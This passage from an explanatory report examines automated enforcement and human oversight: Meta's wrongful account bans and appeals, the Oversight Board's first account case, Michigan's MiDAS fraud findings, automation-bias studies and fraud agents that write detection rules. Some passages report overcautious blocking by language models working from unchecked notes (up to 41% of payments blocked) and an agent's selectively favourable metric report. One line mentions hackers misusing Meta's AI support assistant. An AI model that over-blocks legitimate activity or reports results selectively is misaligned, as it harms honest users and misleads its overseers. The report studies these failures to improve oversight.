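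Strikes protect a user less when software makes the same mistake repeatedly. If she runs a support group for people recovering from self-harm, and the software misclassifies the words they use, she may quickly get five wrong strikes. A reviewer who sees each post separately may not notice the pattern, so a check before the ban should cover the account's whole history.

Accuracy that is acceptable for removing posts may therefore be much too low for disabling accounts, as the handover rule in the previous section implies.

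### The complaints about wrongful bans

In March 2026, Meta told Camille Hanson that it had flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion. She and her husband used them to run an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta said she had broken its rules on fraud and deception, but according to Notebookcheck, it never told her which post was the problem. She appealed. A week later, Meta rejected the appeal, told her it would permanently delete her information and ruled out another review.

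Constantin takes these details from the New York Times, which published several such cases in July. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had taken control of them. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but Meta restored the accounts only after the Times intervened.

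Better labelling won't fix the kind of error in Rodney's case. If hackers post illegal images on someone's account, software can identify the images correctly and a ban will still punish the victim. To avoid that, Meta has to check who controlled the account at the time, using evidence such as the login and password changes in its own example of a stolen account.

Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts replied that older tools had banned all five accounts that the Times asked about. The cases are still evidence about Meta's automated enforcement and how it handles appeals, but if he is right, they are not evidence that the new language models make mistakes. Roberts did not explain in his reply who or what handled the appeals.

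Outsiders can't check which tool banned an account, and Meta's own staff may find it hard to tell. According to Arab48, employees told the Guardian that enforcement combines language models with older classifiers, and that thousands of constantly changing factors affect how the systems rank and classify posts. An older classifier might flag a post and a language model might confirm it, in which case attributing the ban to only one of them would be misleading.

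The complaints predate the March plan. In August 2025 the BBC reported on users who didn't know which post had led to their bans, and over 36,000 people had signed a petition about false bans, according to Slashdot. Later that month, RNZ's *Musician, Pacific leader, Northland grandmother* (2025) described dozens of New Zealanders who believed Meta had wrongly suspended them. Boston 25 News' *50K users say Meta wrongly shut down their Facebook, Instagram accounts* reported more than 51,000 signatures on a similar petition, and by July 2026 Constantin reported more than 60,000.

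A petition signature is weak evidence that someone was wrongly banned, since people sign in sympathy and some users who deny breaking the rules did break them. Reversals are better evidence because Meta itself changed its decision. In New Zealand, as in Rodney's case, some users got their accounts back only after journalists contacted the company. Meta therefore found mistakes on a closer look that its ordinary appeal process had missed. But journalists choose striking cases, so their stories can't show how common such mistakes are.

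Repro Uncensored, which monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account removals on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 rate. The increase is worrying, but the group can count only the cases it learns about, and more people may report their cases as it becomes better known. The 2026 count also covers more than two months before Meta announced its plan.

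The count doesn't separate wrongful bans from justified ones either. Some cases involved political accounts, including accounts supporting President Lula in the days before Brazil's election runoff. Meta denied enforcing its rules according to politics and said that most removals in Brazil followed court orders or election rules. If that is true, a more accurate model would have made little difference to most of those removals.

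### Who decides an appeal

On 19 March, Meta described appeals against account disablement in two places, in different words. On its transparency site, it listed "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" as one of the jobs of its expert teams, which commits it to a human decision. In its news announcement, it said only that people would "continue to play a key role" in such decisions. That could be true even if people only wrote the instructions and software answered every appeal.

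Press reports also differ on who handles appeals. According to Constantin, Meta said in March that AI would handle them, but this does not appear in either announcement. iFeng, citing the Financial Times, reports that human reviewers usually do.

Many users believe that software rejected their appeals. Commenters told the Oversight Board that Meta had rejected appeals within moments, too quickly for a person to have read them. Hanson waited a week, so the timing doesn't show whether her rejection was automated, as Constantin describes it.

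Both accounts could be partly true. Some instant refusals may concern single posts, or date from before Meta published its commitment. Software might reject the appeals it classifies as hopeless and pass the rest to people. But if Meta then tells the user that no further review is possible, as it told Hanson, the software has made the final decision. A person might also approve a recommended refusal in a few seconds, which would satisfy Meta's wording but would not be meaningful human review.

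An audit trail could settle the question for any one case. It would show who decided the appeal, how long they had it open and whether they looked at the user's explanation. For appeals as a whole, Meta could publish the share that a person decided and the share that succeeded. (In the European Union, users also have a legal right to more than a purely automated answer to a complaint, which a later section covers.)

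Human review doesn't guarantee a correct decision either. In one of the BBC's cases, a human moderator reportedly checked a ban in June 2025 and upheld it. Instagram restored the account at the end of July, apologised and said that the user had done nothing wrong. Meta evidently repeated the mistake hours after the BBC asked about the case, when the user lost his Instagram account again and his Facebook account for the first time.

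In May, hackers misused Meta's AI support assistant to get into thousands of Instagram accounts. Meta wants the same assistant to help users see why Meta removed something and how to appeal. That could help people like Hanson who don't know what they did wrong, but only if the assistant has access to the real reason for the decision.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board published its first decision on a permanent ban. Until then it had ruled on individual posts. Its rules still don't allow banned users to appeal to it, so Meta chose and referred this case. A company choosing its own test case is likely to pick one it can defend. The account holder gave the Board no statement.

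In 2025, Meta disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two posts showed a female journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Another made an unsupported sexual allegation against her, and two more contained an anti-gay slur and an apparent sex act in public. The account was close to the number of strikes that leads to a ban but hadn't reached it, so Meta based the ban mainly on the bullseye posts.

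The Board upheld the ban. It considered the bullseyes credible threats to shoot the journalist and thought they encouraged others to do so. It found no sign that they were figurative, and nothing in the posts that the public needed to see. The account's large following made the threats more dangerous. The account holder had kept breaking the rules after repeated warnings, and the Board concluded that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to protect the journalist.

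The account holder's failure to change is poor evidence that a stronger temporary penalty, such as a ban on posting, would also have failed. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but each restriction only blocked live broadcasts. The Board doubts that this penalty works on people who break the rules in ordinary posts. The severity of the threats is a much better reason for the decision.

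The case is also an example of too little enforcement. Meta didn't review either threat promptly, and the journalist had to complain to employees she knew. After a first internal review, Meta removed only the sexual allegation. In a second review, it found the threats, which led to the ban. The Board said that the delay had exposed her to "intolerable risk", and that someone without her contacts would have had no recourse.

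These missed threats wouldn't have lowered Meta's enforcement precision, because that figure covers only what Meta removes. Meta's claim that it found 10% more violations is relevant to missed cases, but the 10% is an average over all violations and may not hold for death threats.

The Board thought the delay was also unfair to the account holder, since earlier penalties might have given him a chance to change. It also found Meta's rules hard to follow. One page says a user may face a 30-day restriction on creating content after five strikes, while another says ten strikes. Meta doesn't publish the full list of restrictions for Instagram, and it doesn't temporarily suspend accounts there for breaking the rules. Reviewers also lack a clear framework for deciding when a threat is serious enough for an immediate ban, so two reviewers could reach different decisions on the same facts.

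The decision then sets out principles for Meta and other platforms. When a platform penalises a user, it should promptly name the rule, the penalty and the ways to appeal, in a language the user understands. The user should have a downloadable record of past violations and keep access to the reasons after a permanent ban. The platform should also disclose what part automation played in the review and the penalty, and whether a government asked for it.

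The Board wants users who appeal to be able to explain in writing why the decision was wrong, for example because the post was satire or someone had stolen the account. It says an appeal doesn't work if the platform runs the same case through the same automated process with the same inputs. It accepts that AI can help with appeals but wants platforms to prioritise human review for "edge cases", especially where a single violation leads to a ban.

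Meta promises more than this on its transparency site, where it says that people make the final decision on every such appeal. The Board's version is also hard to apply because someone has to recognise an edge case, and a model that misjudges a post with high confidence won't flag it as one. A written explanation can help by giving the platform a fact that the model never had. A claim that hackers controlled the account should be reason enough to send the case to a person.

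The Board also asks platforms to publish the number of accounts they disable, with separate totals for immediate bans and bans that result from strikes. Platforms should list the rules behind the immediate bans and publish the figures in a form that allows comparisons by region and language. They should also report how many disabled accounts they referred to law enforcement.

None of these proposals is a formal recommendation. The Board explains in its decision that the case is a pilot and that it expects to make formal recommendations in future account cases. Meta says that it publicly answers every recommendation, and by the end of 2025 it had committed to implementing, or exploring whether it could implement, 80% of the 326 it had answered. Its promise to respond doesn't cover the principles, though it answered all of the Board's questions during this case.

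## Michigan's automated fraud findings, and how well people check machines

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud, often before anyone at its Unemployment Insurance Agency had looked at the case. MiDAS applied fixed rules and was not an AI agent. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". But the state later rechecked tens of thousands of MiDAS's findings and counted the mistakes separately for cases the software decided alone and cases a person also handled. Meta has published no such comparison for account bans, nor has Starling for money-laundering alerts.

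### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared people's benefit claims with their employers' wage records. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. It then applied "logic trees", branching if-then rules that the agency wrote and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, turned into software.

MiDAS treated a failure to answer its questionnaire as fraud. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to reply and people who received paper had 14, after which the software recorded that they had knowingly lied to get benefits. The questionnaire didn't warn them of this. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even when the person indicated that the false information was not deliberate. Intent separates fraud from a mistake, and according to the court, MiDAS had no programming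 that could assess it.

The software then sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. Anyone who didn't appeal within 30 days got a demand letter. If they still didn't pay, MiDAS had the state and federal tax authorities divert their tax refunds to the agency. If the refunds didn't cover the debt, the agency garnished their wages.

Some of the mismatches arose because employers reported wages by the quarter, people claimed benefits by the week, and the agency often spread a quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other nine. Averaging gives $400 for every week, so the person appears to have hidden $3,600 of wages. In the Sixth Circuit case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), claimants alleged that MiDAS automatically found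 fraud whenever someone reported no income for a week in a quarter in which they had earned something.

Many people didn't know about the accusation in time to answer it. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. In May 2014 a staff member opened a fraud case against her, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check the account. She was no longer claiming benefits, and she later admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and not reading letters in the account. A year after the questionnaire was posted, her failure to answer led to a fraud finding. The agency demanded $7,095 for the alleged overpayment, plus a penalty of four times that amount, $28,380.

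In 2014 the agency recorded over 26,000 cases of fraud, more than five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015). FOX 17 (2016), reporting on a state audit, said more than 26,000 appeals were backlogged in April 2015, waiting for a judge. The agency switched off the automatic fraud decisions that August.

### How many findings were wrong

The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), which reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases and that the state had begun rechecking them. The percentage is based on 22,427 rechecked cases, of which 20,965 were not fraud (Michigan Building Trades, 2017). People still quote the 93%, as a University of Michigan explainer (2024) does, but it covers only the cases that the state rechecked first.

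The complete figures are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). This department oversaw the unemployment agency, and its review covered every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed:

| Who handled the case | Findings | Share reversed | Findings reversed (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
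| The software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The 85% figure is the better measure of the error rate for the software alone because it covers all the unappealed cases. If those cases include the first batch, the state reversed about 74% of the remaining ones.

A person could still owe money after a fraud finding was reversed. According to the department, most of the reversed cases involved people who had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The agency had therefore often found a real overpayment but wrongly accused the person of lying, which carried a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. The state did this review itself, and because it rechecked only accusations, the figures can't show how much fraud MiDAS missed.

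Appeals corrected few of the mistakes. They settled only 4,955 fraud findings from the period, about 7%, although the agency later reversed most of the findings that nobody had appealed. A state audit found that judges upheld the accusation in 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The audit's figure covers only people who appealed, so it isn't an error rate for all findings.

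In 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit over the automated findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the agreement as making binding the practices the agency had adopted after August 2015. The state promised to suspend collection under the automated system and to review the system's findings, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

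A separate class action, *Bauserman*, ended in a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people. The plaintiffs said the agency had taken their wages and tax refunds without due process (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022). A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), more than eight years after the agency switched off the automatic decisions.

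Holding individual officials responsible proved harder. In 2021 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that the agency's forms did not adequately tell people they were being accused of fraud, and it let claims against two supervisors proceed. A federal appeals court granted both supervisors immunity in 2023 (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, on FindLaw). The four plaintiffs whose claims against the supervisors remained had received notices and could have appealed before the state took any money, and the court found no earlier case that clearly made this procedure unlawful. It did not decide whether the forms themselves violated the Constitution.

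### What the investigators added

The error rate was 44% when a person was involved, compared with 85% when no one was. The investigators may not account for all of that difference, because the agency didn't choose their cases at random and may have sent them cases with stronger evidence.

A 44% error rate is still terrible for accusations of fraud, and the agency's instructions largely explain it. Staff decided cases using the same logic trees as the software. A person who must record fraud whenever a questionnaire comes back late will make the same mistake as a computer following that rule.

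The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 rechecked cases with staff involvement, of which the agency reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding relied on averaging wages over a quarter, a rule that staff had no authority to drop and that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Among the remaining 9,500 or so cases, the agency reversed about 1,900, or 20%.

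Staff could have prevented some of the other errors. In 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant during the review and learned something new, which it might have learned earlier by phoning. In another 7.5%, useful information had arrived after the original decision, but nobody had gone back to the case.

"Staff involvement" could also mean very little. The agency recorded three fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk. A staff account had opened the cases, but the decisions were logged as "batch", which marked an automatic step. Each case went from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness who reviewed her file still concluded that a staff member had made the decisions, which would have been difficult to disprove without the word "batch" in the log.

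The agency's consultant, CSG Government Solutions, had suggested a somewhat better design, in which MiDAS would only recommend decisions and a member of staff would review each one. But a reviewer who disagreed with the software would have had to send the case to a manager for approval. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants. So reviewers would have found it quicker and safer to agree with the software, and CSG's design might not have protected many claimants from false fraud findings either.

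### What happens when the advice is wrong

Michigan's records are not enough to separate the effect of the reviewer from the effect of the rules. Researchers can separate the two effects in experiments on automation bias, because they decide when the machine gives bad advice and count how many people follow it.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, had 450 ordinary users in Germany, not moderators, report illegal posts on an imitation social network. Each saw 12 posts, two of them illegal under German law, and had to choose the legal provision that an illegal post violated. The cases involved banned symbols, incitement, hate speech and drug sales.

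One group had no AI help. A second group saw one suggested provision with a short reason. The third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. For the two groups with AI help, the researchers made the advice right for one illegal post and wrong for the other. In the third group, the wrong advice contained stronger arguments for the wrong provision than for the others.

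| Share choosing the right provision | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI advice wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

Wrong advice cut accuracy by about 41 percentage points when people saw a single suggestion, but by only 8 when they saw arguments on both sides. The explanation that came with the single suggestion didn't protect people from following wrong advice, and it may have made that advice look more convincing.

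Whether every reviewer should see both sides depends on how often the AI is wrong. On these figures, the single suggestion gives better results overall if the AI is wrong less than about 14% of the time, because people do slightly better with it when the advice is right. That break-even point is rough, since the difference between 86.7% and 82.0% could be due to chance. It still suggests keeping the slower, two-sided format for cases where the AI is more likely to be wrong, and Sekwenz and colleagues also recommend using it selectively.

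People followed wrong advice most often when it was nearly right, such as a suggestion to apply the provision on incitement to a post that was hate speech. They did best when the wrong suggestion had nothing to do with the post. A good agent's mistakes are probably harder for reviewers to catch, because they are more likely to be nearly right.

Participants also explained their choice in writing, and two trained raters scored the explanations. The scores were about the same in all three groups, and wrong advice didn't reliably lower them. A bank that judges its reviewers by how well they write up their cases could therefore miss automation bias.

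The experiment is limited evidence about professional reviewers. The advice was wrong on one of the two illegal posts, a far higher error rate than a useful agent would have. The researchers also excluded people who had reported harmless posts, so the results can't show whether AI advice leads to more false reports.

### Experts, explanations, time and rarity

Professional experience helps people resist a machine's wrong suggestions, but only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced also scored about 80% when the suggestion was right, but below 50% when it was wrong. Radiologists are a closer comparison to fraud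 analysts than social media users are, because they are professionals whose errors can have serious consequences.

For their 2024 paper *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Kasun Amarasinghe, Kit Rodolfa and colleagues had professional fraud analysts review online purchases with and without three popular kinds of explanation for a model's score. These explanations typically list the features of a purchase that pushed the score up or down. They found no evidence that any of the three improved the analysts' work. An earlier study with a less realistic set-up had reached quite different conclusions, so companies have reason to test explanations on their own analysts and cases. A language model's written rationale is easier to read than a list of features, but Sekwenz and colleagues' results suggest that this doesn't make a wrong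 rationale easier to reject.

More time seems to help. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found that people given longer on a case moved further away from an AI's wrong suggestion. In a second experiment, they gave people more time and an explanation on the cases where the model was least confident, which improved decisions when the model was wrong. This would be easy for a busy review team to adopt, but it does nothing for mistakes the model makes confidently.

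In Sekwenz and colleagues' study, people given a single suggestion took a median of about three minutes and 24 seconds when the advice was right. Seeing arguments on both sides added roughly half a minute. In the example at the start of this report, someone who approves the work of 20 agents has 15 seconds per case. Even if professionals work several times faster than the people in the study, 15 seconds leaves them little time to look for a near miss.

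Rare mistakes are also harder to spot than common ones. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Similarly, a reviewer who has approved 99 correct closures in a row may well stop looking properly before the hundredth, although the study didn't involve AI and reading a case file isn't the same as searching a picture.

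### When review adds as many errors as it removes

Reviewers need to catch mistakes and leave correct decisions alone. Overturning even a small share of correct decisions can undo most of the benefit of catching mistakes.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers correct 60% of the wrong ones, which removes 30 errors, but they also wrongly overturn 3% of the 950 right ones, which adds about 28. The total falls from 50 errors to about 48. If each review takes five minutes, the reviewers spend about 83 hours.

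Nobody involved need have been careless. A reviewer who leaves 97% of correct recommendations alone sounds reliable, but there are 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so there are many more chances to spoil a good decision than to fix a bad one. If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that reviewers correct and w the share of right ones that they overturn, review reduces the number of errors only when

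e × c > (1 − e) × w

With c at 60% and w at 3%, the result depends heavily on how good the machine is:

| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 | 510 | 4 | 344 |
| 200 | 120 | 24 | 104 |
| 50 | 30 | 28 | 48 |
| 10 | 6 | 30 | 34 |

The error rate in the top row is roughly that of MiDAS when it worked alone. Even a mediocre reviewer who was free to disagree would have prevented most of those false accusations. In the bottom row, the same reviewer more than triples the number of errors. Real reviewers would probably overturn fewer decisions as they came to trust a better machine, but they would also catch fewer of its mistakes.

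A count of errors gives each one equal weight, but some are usually worse than others. If the 30 corrections lift wrongful account bans and the 28 new errors let spammers back in, the review is well worth having. But most people would say it does serious harm if reviewers catch 30 spammers and ban 28 innocent people. The costs in the handover formula from the section on moderation models matter as much here as the counts.

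Having a second reviewer check the overrides is often the improvement that takes the least extra work. In the example, reviewers overturned only 58 recommendations, and almost half of those changes were mistakes. Suppose a second reviewer, with more time for each case, reverses 80% of the mistaken changes and 10% of the good ones. That would leave about 29 errors instead of 48 and take 58 extra reviews. This check carries the same danger as CSG's plan for Michigan, where only disagreement brought extra scrutiny. To avoid it, the company can mix the overrides with a similar number of cases in which the reviewer agreed with the machine, and not tell the second reviewer which cases are overrides.

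### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that requiring a person to oversee the machine, the usual response to these problems, can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide it, because they don't reliably judge when an algorithm is wrong and explanations do little to help.

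His second claim follows from the first. If the oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives the public a false sense of security. An agency can then adopt a flawed or controversial system it might otherwise have had to abandon, because it can say that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the person who approved the decision tends to be blamed, while the managers who bought the system and the company that built it escape much of the blame.

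In the Michigan lawsuits, FAST and CSG asked the court to dismiss the claims against them, arguing in part that staff had taken part in the cases, so MiDAS had not "entirely" decided them. The judge refused because the staff had applied the same logic trees. If the companies had won that argument, a staff member's name on a file might have been enough to shield them from these claims, even if that person had changed nothing.

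Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. By Green's reasoning, that is not much of a safeguard unless the person who takes over can do more than confirm the discrepancy. (European law has a similar difficulty in defining real human intervention, which a later section covers.)

Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green wants it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public, or its representatives, should then be able to examine the case and reject it. This shifts some of the burden of proof from the individual reviewer to the institution. Green doesn't want to remove people and leave the algorithm in charge.

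Green's argument is strongest against review that nobody has tested, which probably describes most review. It doesn't show that all review is useless. In the radiology experiment, experienced readers resisted wrong advice much better than beginners, and in Sekwenz and colleagues' study, a change in screen design raised accuracy from 46% to 74% when the advice was wrong. If training and design make that much difference, a company can measure how well its reviewers perform and try to improve them. Such measurement also fits Green's demand for evidence.

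### How to test the reviewers

The most direct test of reviewers is to plant cases with known answers in their ordinary queue. Some should carry a wrong recommendation, to measure how many mistakes reviewers correct, and others a right one, to measure how many good decisions they overturn. A bank could plant the beach café case from the section on Starling and FIS, with the owner's second account in the bank's records but missing from the agent's summary. Most planted mistakes should be subtle, because obvious ones would make reviewers look better than they are.

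The test needs a lot of cases. If reviewers correct 30 of 50 planted mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. If they wrongly overturn 12 of 400 correct recommendations, the true rate could be from about 1.5% to 5%. In the earlier example, with 50 wrong recommendations in 1,000 and 60% of them corrected, review does some good on balance at 1.5% and harm at 5%, so even 450 planted cases wouldn't show whether it helps. A company can usually collect enough cases to measure a team long before it has enough to judge one person fairly.

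Planting mistakes to test reviewers also changes the catch rate being measured. If reviewers know that one case in 20 is a test, mistakes are no longer so rare, and they will probably look harder. This is good for the customers in the queue, but the company shouldn't expect the same catch rate after the planting stops.

In a blind second review, another reviewer decides a real case without seeing the machine's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, and the company compares the two decisions. Suppose reviewers who see the recommendation agree with it 97% of the time, while those who don't see it reach the same answer 85% of the time. The 12-point gap is an estimate of how much the recommendation influences people. It doesn't show which group is right, because the recommendation may have kept some reviewers from making mistakes. Someone with more expertise has to examine the cases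 where the two groups disagree.

The override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, is easy to collect and easy to misread. A rate of 1% could mean an excellent agent or a reviewer who approves everything. A higher rate doesn't necessarily mean better review. The reviewers in the example overturned 58 recommendations in 1,000, and someone who picked 58 at random would have the same override rate but would correct about three errors and add 55. Changes in the rate are more informative. If it drops from 6% to 1% in the month that the queue doubles, and the agent hasn't changed, the reviewers have probably stopped checking.

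Protected time means a reviewer can spend as long as a case needs without missing a target or losing pay. A minimum time per case is a weaker protection, because people can leave a case open while they do something else. Review time is expensive, and a company that has promised its shareholders a 90% saving will be reluctant to give much of it back, so it should include that time in its cost estimate before buying the agent.

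These tests can miss an error in the rule itself, because whoever decides the right answers to the planted cases may apply the same rule. If Michigan's agency had written the answers in 2014, it would presumably have used its own logic trees. Staff who averaged a claimant's wages and found fraud would then have scored full marks, and a blind second reviewer with the same instructions would have agreed with them. To catch such an error, the answers have to come from someone who is free to reject the rule. Michigan's appeal judges already had that freedom, and at the rate the 2016 audit reported, they were rejecting more than nine in ten fraud findings.

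## Agents that can change detection rules or account access

A reviewer who wrongly closes an alert makes a mistake about one customer, but a mistake in a rule affects everyone the rule covers, as Michigan's practice of averaging wages did. Agents' mistakes can spread in the same way, because some agents now help write and test detection rules and others can change who has access to an account.

*SeqLLM* (2026) reports that one model at the payment service WeChat Pay scores about 50 million merchants a day. If a change to a detector of that scale made it wrongly flag one more merchant in a thousand, it would affect 50,000 merchants. An agent that decided cases one at a time and got 5% wrong would have to handle a million cases to make as many mistakes.

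### How a team tunes a rule

Suppose a bank holds every transfer above £2,000 to a payee the customer added that day. Scammers have noticed and now ask their victims for £1,900. Someone on the fraud team, or an agent, proposes lowering the threshold to £1,500.

The team first replays the proposal on past data. Software applies both thresholds to, say, the last three months of transfers and counts how many transfers each would have held and how many of those were fraudulent. A replay is quick and inconveniences nobody, but it covers only fraud the bank already knows about.

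The next step is to run the new rule silently beside the live one on real payments, recording what it would have done without holding anything. Ant International, a payments company, did this with several scoring models from 8 June to 2 August 2026. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) reports that the new model caught about 30% of risky transactions within a 0.5% budget, against 17% and 7% for two alternatives. None of the models stopped a payment, so the company could wait to see which payments turned out badly. These are scoring models rather than agents, but an agent's rule could run silently in the same way.

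If the silent run goes well, the team releases the rule to a small share of customers, perhaps 1%. It should select customers at random rather than payments, because otherwise a scammer whose transfer fails can keep trying until the old rule handles it. A small release will reveal a serious mistake but not a subtle weakness. If one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, 1% of a million payments contains about ten frauds, too few to show whether the new rule catches more of them. But those 10,000 payments are enough to show whether the rule holds three times as many payments as the replay predicted. The team then extends the release in steps, and rolls back to the previous version if holds or complaints pass a preset limit.

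An agent can do nearly all the work before a detection rule is released. It can search missed fraud for a pattern, write the rule, run the replay and compare the silent run with the forecast. It shouldn't also decide whether to release the rule, because it would be judging its own proposal.

*What Agentic AI Actually Changes in Fraud Prevention* (2026), by the software company Feedzai, lists rule testing among the jobs that agents can do and says that most institutions still update their rules monthly, but it gives no results. The public evidence on agents that tune live rules consists of company claims like these, while the studies that report measurements replay past data.

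### Rules that language models proposed

*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), from Ohio State University and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, is the study closest to an agent tuning its own rules. It uses one language model to give each payment a risk level from 1 to 5, with levels 4 and 5 blocked by default. Once a week, an agent receives a summary of past mistakes and suggests conditions that might have caught them, such as an amount above some threshold. Ordinary software combines the conditions into candidate rules, tests them on past payments and accepts at most five new blocking rules. A rule can only block a payment at level 3 or release one at level 4.

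Tan and colleagues replayed nine weeks of payments in order. Of the 16,140 payments, 813 were fraudulent. Because fraud takes time to confirm, each week's rules could use only outcomes from at least two weeks earlier. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rules raised recall by 7.3 percentage points and precision by 5.4, catching about 59 more frauds while blocking only about 18 more payments. Recall was also 8.1 points higher than for a periodically retrained conventional model, though the small difference in precision could be due to chance.

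The researchers also tried a version in which the model kept written notes on its past mistakes and no software checked them. The table gives the share of payments that each version blocked. About 5% of the payments were fraud.

| Model | No rules or notes | Checked rules | Unchecked notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.0% | 6.1% | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.1% | 4.6% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 6.4% | 41.4% |

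The notes helped the models catch more fraud but also led them to block many honest payments. GPT-5.4 blocked 41.4% of all payments, which must have included at least 38% of the honest ones.

The software check therefore matters a great deal, and it is fairly lenient. It requires roughly 84% confidence that a rule is precise enough, so a rule whose true precision exactly equalled the required minimum would pass about one time in six. The agent can suggest up to about 30 conditions to combine with each amount. Used singly and in pairs, 30 conditions make 465 candidate rules per amount, and some of those will appear precise enough by chance. Other requirements, such as matching at least ten frauds in earlier data, reduce this risk, but Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't formally correct for the number of rules they test.

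Waiting for outcomes also limits how fast an agent can respond to a new attack. An agent may write a rule in seconds, but the evidence to check it can take weeks to arrive. In the eighth week, 206 of the 235 frauds came from one coordinated burst. The agent couldn't learn from it because those outcomes would have become available only after the replay ended. The scoring model still caught much of the burst by comparing each payment with the customer's recent history.

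A study at eBay gives better evidence on how long such rules last. In *Patching the Blind Spots*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three language models a summary of an existing fraud detector and asked for rules based on information the detector underused. The models only proposed rules, so they weren't agents. Software discarded rules that didn't work or didn't pick out more fraud than average, then calculated each remaining rule's lift, which is the fraud rate among the payments the rule flags divided by the rate among all payments with similarly high scores.

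The lifts adjust the detector's ranking. If p is the share of payments that score no higher than this one, the adjustment is

new odds = p / (1 − p) × lift₁ × lift₂ × …

with one lift for each rule that the payment matches. A payment at the 99th percentile has odds of 99 to 1. A rule with a lift of 2 makes them 198 to 1, which moves it to about the 99.5th percentile. The system averages the results over many separately generated sets of rules. Switching the rules off restores the original score exactly.

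Qu and colleagues calculated the lifts on data from February 2026 and replayed the next seven months without changing anything. At equal recall, precision was 5.6 percentage points higher than with eBay's older production detector alone (95% interval 4.3 to 7.1), and it was higher every month. This gain was at the high-precision cut-offs that matter most to the business. At lower-precision cut-offs, the rules made results slightly worse, and on a public benchmark they made almost no difference.

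In one test, 44% of the rules one model proposed named features that did not exist, though the software caught these. The rules with the highest lifts came from the model whose rules later did worst, so a high lift on past data is a weak reason to release a rule. The biggest gap, which Qu and colleagues acknowledge, is that they didn't compare the language models with an ordinary program that searches data for rules, which might have done as well at lower cost. eBay has not deployed the system.

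*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a sensible way to compare an agent with human rule writers. The email-security company Sublime Security removes one human-written rule from its agent's reference material, gives the agent a malicious email that the rule had caught, and asks it to write a replacement. The company can then compare the two rules on the same labelled emails.

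### When higher precision means less fraud found

Suppose a bank tells an agent to reduce false alerts, and the agent reports this result for a month of data:

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Precision | 5% | 10% |
| Real cases found | 500 | 400 |

The agent can truthfully report 60% fewer alerts and double the precision. The bank also misses 100 cases that it used to find.

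The change could still be worthwhile. At five minutes per alert, the new rule saves 500 hours of analysts' time, or five hours for each missed case. If that time costs £40 an hour, the change saves money only when the average missed case costs less than £200, which isn't true of scams that empty savings accounts.

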